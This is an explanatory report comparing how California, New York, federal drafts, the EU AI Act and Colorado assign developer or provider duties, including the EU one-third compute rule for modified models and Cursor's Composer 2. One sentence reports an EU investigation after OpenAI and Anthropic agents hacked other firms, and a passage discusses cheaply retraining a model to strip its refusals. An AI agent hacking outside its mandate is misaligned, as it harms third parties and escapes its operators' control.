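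In an early dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reported in February. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

New York's law also separates the duty to act from liability for harm. A large frontier developer may still argue that another person or factor caused the damage, and the law gives injured people no new right to sue over violations.

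### California's annual review

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting with recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules, as well as comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also look for simple definitions that outsiders can check and companies can apply before training.

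These aims can conflict. A single compute figure is simple to check, but it becomes less useful if smaller training runs produce equally dangerous models. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The department's instructions are also relevant to the example of A and B. Under those instructions, the term "frontier developer" should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which suggests that the legislature did not want it to include everyone who retrains a frontier model. The department could recommend making that explicit and adding a rule for shared training.

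The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to change the law. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model. New York's office must recommend changes in annual reports from 2028, but it can use its rulemaking power before then.

### Federal pre-emption

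As of early December 2026, no federal statute had replaced either state's definitions. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law does so. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order in December 2025. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), published by the Washington Legal Foundation in June, argued that pre-emption would still need a bipartisan compromise. It also found that several steps under the order were late. The Commerce Department had delayed its evaluation of state laws, which held up a possible federal reporting standard. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against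 Colorado's AI law, not California's or New York's.

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, counts only companies with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers. This would exclude most volunteer projects and any consortium with no revenue of its own. The draft would also let the Commerce Department make rules on which modifications are "substantial" or "material", which could clarify some of the cases that the state laws leave open.

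For three years, the federal draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as acts "performed or directed by a developer" before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and evaluation. "Directed" deals with contractors more clearly than "initiated" because it covers work that a company supervises throughout. The draft would probably block SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Bullock calls it the best federal framework so far, but opposes it as written because he thinks courts would apply the ban more widely than that.

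Senators have also negotiated a separate bill. The draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by the midterm elections in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the mixture of state laws to survive the elections, but think a federal standard could follow once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

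## The provider as the party that puts the model on the market: the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a company can be responsible for a model it did not help train. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its main duties on the "provider". Under Article 3(3), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it.

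"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. This can include giving a model away, so a company that publishes free weights to attract customers can be a provider. A student who posts a model as a hobby probably isn't one. The Act covers providers based inside or outside the EU, according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

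The Act also uses training compute differently from the laws of California and New York. Those laws use a figure of 10^26 operations to help determine both which models they cover and who the developer is. Under the Act, compute helps to classify a model but doesn't determine who its provider is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, would be a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold.

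### Commissioned models

If a bank pays a laboratory to train a model and the bank then sells access to it under its own name, the bank is the provider in the EU. The Commission confirms this in its guidelines. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In California, both the bank and the laboratory might be frontier developers if the model was large enough, because the bank initiated the training and the laboratory carried it out.

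It makes sense to treat the bank as the provider because it decides whether to release the model and on what terms. Its name is also on the product, so customers and regulators can easily find it. But the laboratory knows much more about the model. The bank has to document the training and testing, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, and most of the information it needs is in the laboratory's records. Because the laboratory isn't the provider, the bank should secure access to those records in the contract.

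The answer is less clear if the buyer did not order the model. In an earlier example, Heron's maker sold the finished model, with exclusive rights, to a company that released it under its own name. Article 3(3) doesn't quite fit either company, because the maker didn't release Heron under the maker's name and the buyer neither developed it nor had it developed. The Commission's approach to models inside other firms' products suggests that the maker is the provider, because selling Heron to a buyer in the EU is the first supply there. If the buyer had ordered Heron before training began, the buyer would be the provider. Two companies selling the same model under their own brands could therefore have different duties because one signed its contract earlier.

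### Consortia, repositories and other firms' products

The Commission gives further examples in the guidelines, though it says each real case needs its own assessment:

| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C hosts | A |
| A consortium has several parties develop a model and places it on the market | Usually the coordinator, but possibly the consortium itself |
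| A builds its own model into its own product and sells the product in the EU | A, which is also the provider of the product |
| A supplies its model in the EU to B, which builds it into a product | A; B may be the provider of the product |
| A supplies its model outside the EU to B, which sells a product containing it in the EU | A, unless A has clearly excluded the EU |
| As in the previous row, but A has clearly excluded the EU | B, which may also be the provider of the product |

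The consortium rule avoids some of the trouble that shared training causes in California, where each member can argue that its own contribution is below the threshold. The EU counts the model's total training compute and usually holds the coordinator that releases the model responsible for it. The rule works less well for a volunteer project with no coordinator and no commercial activity, whose model might have no provider until a business builds it into a product.

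In the repository example, uploading the model places it on the market, so A is the provider even though people download the model from C's website. The Commission also counts a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a model and used it only to assess loan applications could therefore be the model's provider.

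Further training by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. Another firm that modifies the model for its own purposes becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission normally considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### When the maker excludes the EU

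Suppose Heron's maker is in the United States and supplies the model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The Commission treats Heron as placed on the EU market when the app goes on sale there. Heron's maker is then the provider of the model, although it has never dealt with a European customer.

The maker can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover both using Heron directly and building it into products meant for the EU. If the Canadian firm sells the app in France anyway, it becomes the provider of Heron too. Any breach of contract is a separate matter between the two companies.

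This rule ensures that every model reaching European users has a provider. However, it can give duties to a company badly placed to carry them out. The Canadian firm would have to summarise training data that it has probably never seen. If the model had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the firm would also have to evaluate and reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission offers no lighter set of duties for a firm in this position. The rule is probably most useful as a deterrent, because it gives product makers a strong reason to avoid models whose makers have excluded the EU.

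The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. But the Commission expects a free and open-source licence to let anyone use the model with very few restrictions. A licence that forbids use in the EU would probably fail that test, so the Canadian firm couldn't rely on it for the exemption, even with open weights.

It is also uncertain how a maker of open weights can effectively exclude the EU. A sentence in the licence might be enough, or the maker might also have to block downloads from European addresses. The Commission specifies neither in its guidelines.

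### Models and systems

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, while a system is the product that people use. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), from an international law firm, gives the example of Microsoft Copilot, a system built on top of a model. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot. The definition in Article 3(3) applies at both levels, but the duties are very different:

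| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the duties | Broad abilities, with more duties for systemic risk | The intended purpose, such as recruitment, or a safety role in a regulated product |
| Main duties | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary; for systemic risk, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment |
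| Who enforces them | The Commission, through its AI Office | Mainly national authorities |

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Some providers can carry it out themselves, while others need an outside body to do it.

For the hospital's medical assistant, Heron's maker would be the provider of the model, and the application builder would normally be the provider of the system. Neither one's compliance would substitute for the other's. This division makes sense because the maker can test what Heron can do, while the builder knows that nurses will use it to answer questions about patients. But the division works only if the builder can find out enough about Heron.

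### How another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system

A system can change after its first sale, so the Act also has rules for replacing the provider. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. The companies may agree to divide the obligations differently.
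- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Under Article 25(3), the manufacturer of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is also the provider of any high-risk system that is a safety component of the product and carries the manufacturer's name.

A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk recruitment system becomes the system's provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, so a company that puts its name on someone else's unmodified model doesn't clearly become a provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed.

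A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. It must also affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, or change the purpose that the assessment covered. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to assess existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a tool that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider.

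Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system each year on recent applications, or use the vendor's own settings to lower the score an applicant needs. Either change could affect who gets an interview, but whether it makes the retailer a provider depends largely on what the vendor anticipated in its original assessment. Assessing a wide range of changes in advance is more work for the vendor, but it makes customers less likely to become providers by accident.

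A system's risk can change even when nobody has modified it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others, including one that warns staff when a patient's condition worsens. The vendor of the surgical risk system then makes a planned update to improve its accuracy for older patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the warning system may become less reliable. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, and the warning system hasn't changed, so Article 25 doesn't make anyone newly responsible for how the systems work together.

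### The recruiting tool

In Schnurr's clearest example of a changed purpose, a company licenses another company's general-purpose chat system, which is not high-risk, and uses it to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. The company hasn't retrained the model or altered the chat system, but it has given the system a new purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

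It is reasonable to make the company responsible for the tool, because the company knows that the tool will help to choose employees and can decide what human checks to require. The chat system's supplier, by contrast, may have thousands of customers and not know that one of them is ranking CVs. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't seem to require the company, as the new provider, to tell the supplier about the change. But the company may know little about the model's weaknesses, such as whether it ranks equally good candidates differently depending on their names.

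Article 25(2) partly addresses this. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it has to cooperate with the new provider. Since July 2026, this duty has expressly included sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The earlier version was vaguer, and in June Schnurr had asked for guidance on what documents and access a new provider could expect.

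However, the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The supplier of a general-purpose chat system has an obvious reason to prohibit this in its terms. The recruiting company would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to help under Article 25(2). It might still be entitled to some help under Article 25(4), a separate rule on suppliers, but Schnurr considers the relationship between the two rules unclear.

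The answer is less obvious when an employer gives all its staff the same chat system as a general assistant. HR staff might use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' qualifications, but still rank the candidates themselves. If that use changed the system's purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems. But if it didn't, an employer could avoid the rules by never officially describing the assistant as a recruiting tool, even if its staff relied on it heavily.

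Schnurr warns that setting the bar too low could undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The paper's publisher, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), received support or input for the series from members including Microsoft, which sells such assistants, although the views are Schnurr's own. The warning is still reasonable, because a full conformity assessment would be excessive for an employer whose staff occasionally ask an assistant to summarise a CV.

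AI agents make the question harder, because an agent with access to a company's files and email might start screening applicants as part of a broader task without anyone having decided to use it for that purpose. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to this case and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says more broadly that real supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

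### Enforcement and the later dates

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

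The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which could help a company such as the recruiting-tool maker if a model's provider withholds documentation.

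In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, because most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

The Act's first serious test may concern who counts as a provider. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so it may not yet be the provider of a model it is still testing. The Act also exempts testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

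The Commission reads the duties more broadly. It says in its guidelines that a model's life begins with the main training run and that companies must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout it. It also expects a company to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, even if training has not finished. This reading makes sense for preventing harm, since a dangerous model can cause damage before its release, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording of Article 3(3), especially for a model never released in the EU.

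The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules. The law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee the rules were late.

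The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the company with the recruiting tool does not have to meet a provider's duties until December 2027. If it lawfully puts the tool on the market before then, it can keep selling the tool under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate set of rules, so Article 25(3) will no longer make a machine's manufacturer the provider of an AI safety component. It gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. Previously, the same company had to provide both. A group can no longer change its regulator simply by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

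Companies still lack much of the promised guidance. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that on 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Its separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification were still in preparation in June, according to Schnurr. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both as planned guidance.

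Technical standards are also incomplete. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Providers of these models can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

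## How much change to a model makes someone its developer

Lawmakers have not wanted every firm that fine-tunes someone else's model to take on a developer's duties. The EU, California and New York base the distinction mainly on the amount or cost of the computing involved. Colorado instead considers whether the change gives a system a new use.

### The EU's one-third rule

According to the preamble to the AI Act, a company can create a new model by modifying an existing one, but the Act doesn't specify when that company becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in its 2025 guidelines, under which a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

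Those qualities are hard to measure, so the Commission uses compute as an indicator. The modifier normally becomes a provider if:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

Training Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, took 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the line is at 1.2 × 10^24. Suppose two firms retrain Heron, with its 40 billion active parameters, on different amounts of new text:

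| | Firm just above the line | Firm just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| New training text | 5.2 trillion tokens | 4.8 trillion tokens |
| Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^24 |
| Share of Heron's training compute | 34.7% | 32.0% |
| Provider of the modified model? | Yes | Normally no |

The firm above the threshold has a provider's duties, but only for its own modification. It has to document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. It doesn't have to reconstruct Heron's original training. The firm below the threshold has none of these duties, although its version may differ from the original almost as much as the other firm's does.

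The line is less sharp in practice than it appears in the table. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, and these two firms' compute differs by only about 8%, so either could make an honest estimate that puts it on the wrong side.

The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified version does too, so a modifier whose change exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission expressly limits the documentation and data duties to the modification, but not these heavier duties. It argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

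A modifier can also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk. A modified model's total compute includes the compute that produced the original model. A firm that added 7 × 10^24 operations to Heron would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^25, just above the systemic-risk threshold.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many modifiers won't know how much compute went into the original model. The Commission has a substitute line for modifiers that can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it. The line is a third of either the Act's threshold for systemic risk or the Commission's own threshold for general-purpose models:

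| Original model | Substitute line for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The substitutes are cautiously low, because most models in each group took more compute to train than the threshold. If Heron's maker kept its training figures secret, the line would fall from 1.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, and a modifier would cross it by retraining Heron on about 140 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A modifier can therefore take on duties because another company withheld a figure. The modifier has good reason to ask for that figure, though Heron's maker has little reason to provide it.

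The substitute figure for systemic-risk models would also rise if the EU raised the 10^25 threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

### Whose modification is it?

The one-third rule applies only to other companies' changes, because the Commission treats a provider's own further training as work on the same model. Under an earlier draft of the guidelines, a provider's own modifications could have created a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

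When a customer fine-tunes a model through the owner's service, the Commission decides case by case who made the change and considers control of the weights an important factor. This suggests that the owner made the change, even if the customer chose all the data. Later answers from the Commission also tie the duties to how much the model was modified and to operational control of the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

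The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the one-third criterion at the time. It expects more to meet it as companies use more compute to modify models, so the rule is mainly aimed at future modifications.

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, set numerical thresholds for when fine-tuning a model made a company a developer. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million.

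SB 1047's threshold is close to the EU's for the smallest models the bill covered, because a third of 10^26 is 3.3 × 10^25. But a firm that modified a model trained with 10^27 operations would need to add more than 3.3 × 10^26 operations to meet the EU's test, about 11 times as much as under SB 1047. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for the largest models, which are probably where a modification could do the most harm.

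The cost condition was added late, and an earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, had only the compute figure. The condition would have made little difference at first. Under the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, so a firm that used exactly that much compute would have been exempt only if chips rented for less than about 60 cents an hour. The condition would have exempted more firms as computing became cheaper, because the bill would have adjusted the $10 million for general inflation, not for the price of computing. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027.

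A fine-tuned copy below the line was meant to be a "covered model derivative". Unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies changed without fine-tuning were also derivatives. The original model's developer would have kept some responsibility for all of them. Its safety protocol would have had to explain how it would test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against such harm. But it would have had to be able to shut down derivatives, and to report incidents involving them, only if it controlled them.

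This was a sensible way to avoid leaving nobody responsible for small modifications, but in the final version the legislature also added the $10 million condition to the definition of fine-tuned derivatives. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake. The July version that Foley (2024) described counted copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as derivatives and did not mention cost.

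Courts never had to resolve the problem, because the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records.

### New York's distillation clause

The original version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule for distilled models, which can gain much of a parent model's ability with little compute of their own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a distilled model as a frontier model if training its parent took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, and the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million.

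The clause covered a new model only if it was smaller than its parent and had similar capabilities. The parent also had to qualify through its own compute and cost, so a model distilled from a distilled model was not covered unless it qualified on its own.

The bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The law firm Burgher Gray criticised the $5 million line as a trap for startups. Its *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the example of a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to comply with the full law, but that startup could not have spent enough to be a large developer. Cooley treats the $5 million line as part of the test for a large developer, but in the text of the bill it applied only to distilled models.

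The clause would have mattered more for a company that had already spent $150 million training a frontier model and then distilled a competitor's model for $6 million. It would have had to write a safety protocol for the resulting model too, and could not have released that model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's original act could also make a company responsible for a model it had not changed. If a large developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over the developer's duties. The buyer in the earlier example, which released a finished model under its own name, would therefore have counted as the developer if it had bought full rights to a large enough model.

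New York removed both rules when the State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original article with definitions modelled on California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's law. The governor's published objection, in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, was a general one about broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Under the new text, a distilled model probably counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, however capable its parent was.

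### Colorado's test of use

Colorado's test does not use a compute threshold. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers systems that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.

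Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A company becomes a developer if it makes such a change and the change brings the system under the law. A firm that set up a Heron chatbot to score loan applicants and sold it to banks would be a developer, even if it did no training. It would have to tell the banks about the system's intended uses, known limitations and training data, as far as it knew them.

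The law also releases an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company changes the system's use. This is fair to a supplier that never intended its system to score loan applicants. But unlike the EU's current rules for high-risk systems, the provision doesn't expressly require the earlier developer to help the new one.

If a bank made the same change only for its own use, it would not be a developer, because Colorado exempts systems that a company develops for internal purposes and doesn't offer to others. The bank would still have a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the system. Changes that affect a system's performance but not its use are "material updates". The developer has to notify deployers about these updates, but making them doesn't make anyone a new developer.

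### Four hard examples

Compute is a poor measure of some changes to a model. The table applies three tests to four of these changes. The SB 1047 results assume that the original model was large enough to be covered and that the $10 million condition on derivatives was a mistake.

| Change | EU one-third rule | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap training weakens safeguards | Modifier is far below the line | Derivative; original developer keeps some duties | Irrelevant unless the use changes |
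| Several firms make small changes in succession | Depends on which version is the "original" | Each version is a derivative | Only a change of use matters |
| A firm merges two models | Unclear whether the merger counts as a large modification | Derivative of both | Only a change of use matters |
| A firm adds tools without training | No training compute, so below the line | Derivative; original developer keeps some duties | New developer if the tools create a covered use |

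Suppose a firm retrains Heron on 100 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant agrees to every request. This takes 2.4 × 10^19 operations, 50,000 times fewer than the EU's threshold, but it may still remove many of Heron's refusals. Williams and colleagues cite several studies on removing or weakening safety training, including one on doing so cheaply. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. However, the Commission gives no example of a modifier becoming a provider below the threshold, so a firm could reasonably assume that it has no duties.

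If the original model poses systemic risk, its provider remains responsible for assessing that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission's explanation for the one-third threshold also suggests that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is reasonable for the removal of refusals, which attackers would obviously try, but less reasonable for training on an unusual combination of specialist data that only the modifier has.

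Responsibility can also become unclear when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose four firms retrain Heron one after another, each adding 30% to the compute already in the version it receives. The total grows from 3.6 × 10^24 to about 1.03 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the "original model" is the version each firm received, none of them crosses the one-third line. The final model would then have enough compute to trigger the extra duties but no obvious provider to carry them out.

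If the original model is always Heron, the second firm crosses the threshold, because it adds 1.4 × 10^24 operations. This reading would prevent later changes from falling below the threshold only because earlier changes had raised it. But the second firm would have duties while the first, which made the same proportional change, would not. The Commission doesn't specify which reading is right. It would help to make each modifier record the compute it added and pass the running total to the next one.

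A firm can merge two models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them, which can take almost no compute. Suppose the two models have the same design and each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The Commission counts the compute behind both sets of weights, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the Commission would presume that it poses systemic risk. But it is unclear whether the firm has used more than a third of the original compute, since it has used almost none if only the averaging counts.

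Counting the second model's training as part of the modification makes more sense, since that is what the firm added to the first. Otherwise, the merged model might have no provider, because neither of the original makers created it. But under this reading, a two-person company could take on all the duties for systemic risk by merging two models in an afternoon. The total should include shared training only once. If both models were fine-tuned versions of Heron, adding their full totals would count Heron's training twice, and the Commission gives no rule for this case.

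Tools can make a model more useful to an attacker without changing its weights. A firm might give Heron a web browser, a way to run code, and a database of software flaws. SB 1047 listed access to tools or data as a modification, so the original developer would have had to consider this risk in its testing. In the EU, the firm would probably be the provider of a new system but not of a new model. If the system had no high-risk purpose, the firm would have few duties, even though the tools might help an attacker more than a large amount of extra training would.

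### Predictability and small firms

Despite these examples, lawmakers still have reason to use compute, because firms can estimate it in advance and regulators can check it. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the similar compute test for general-purpose models covers their models. The one-third rule is less predictable because it also depends on another company's figures, but a firm doing ordinary fine-tuning can usually be sure it is far below the threshold.

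A compute threshold also exempts most small firms without requiring each to apply. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi defended the bill partly for this reason, since nearly all of it applied only to companies that spent $100 million training a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning one that expensive, or rented out very large computer clusters. The Commission also gives a reason for using a proportion instead of a fixed figure. Training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat otherwise similar modifications differently.

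The main weakness is that the amount of compute used to change a model indicates little about the harm the change could cause. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and says it will look for other criteria that smaller companies could apply easily.

### Tests of capability and purpose

A capability test would check whether a modified model can do something dangerous that the original could not. An early draft of SB 1047 applied a version of this test to original models, defining a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable severe harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that this included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning or other later changes.

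Such a test could cover all four hard examples if it measured the model with its tools and with weakened safeguards. But a firm would have to test its model to find out whether it had a duty to test it. Some of that testing, such as checking whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, requires specialists and sensitive information that most small firms don't have. Two competent testers could also get different results, so a firm might learn that it was a developer only after a regulator disagreed with its findings.

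A purpose test is much easier to apply, because a firm usually knows what it is building a product for. It works well for loan scoring or recruitment, where the harm depends heavily on the setting, but badly for misuse, since people who remove a model's refusals rarely advertise their purpose. Schnurr also notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be difficult to identify. Companies can sometimes avoid such a test through their terms of use. For example, Colorado's law excludes a chatbot if its usage policy prohibits using its content for the decisions the law covers and nobody markets, configures or intends it for those decisions.

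Another option is to keep a compute threshold but add a rule for anyone who deliberately removes safeguards, regardless of how much compute they use. This would directly address the dangerous change that takes the least compute. The rule would need an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to test a model, and it would miss firms that weaken safeguards by accident.

Williams and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary guidance for modifiers and requiring original developers to reduce the risks of later modifications. They would add targeted duties for modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, such as testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities. This approach avoids regulating every firm that fine-tunes a model, but it makes the original developer responsible for changes it can only partly predict. It could also lead developers to restrict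 useful modifications along with harmful ones.

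## One model under each definition: Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2 is a coding model released in March 2026 by the US company Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its AI code editor, where the model is available. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it much further and sold the result under its own brand. Who is responsible for such a model depends on which of the definitions in the earlier sections is used.

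### The disclosure dispute

In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the model's quality to its "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an existing model more of the broad training it began with. Cursor didn't mention in the post whose model it had continued to train.

The base model's identity came out within hours. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found its ID by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging server. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. Cursor then confirmed the base model. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time, which Cursor did in May when it launched Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint.

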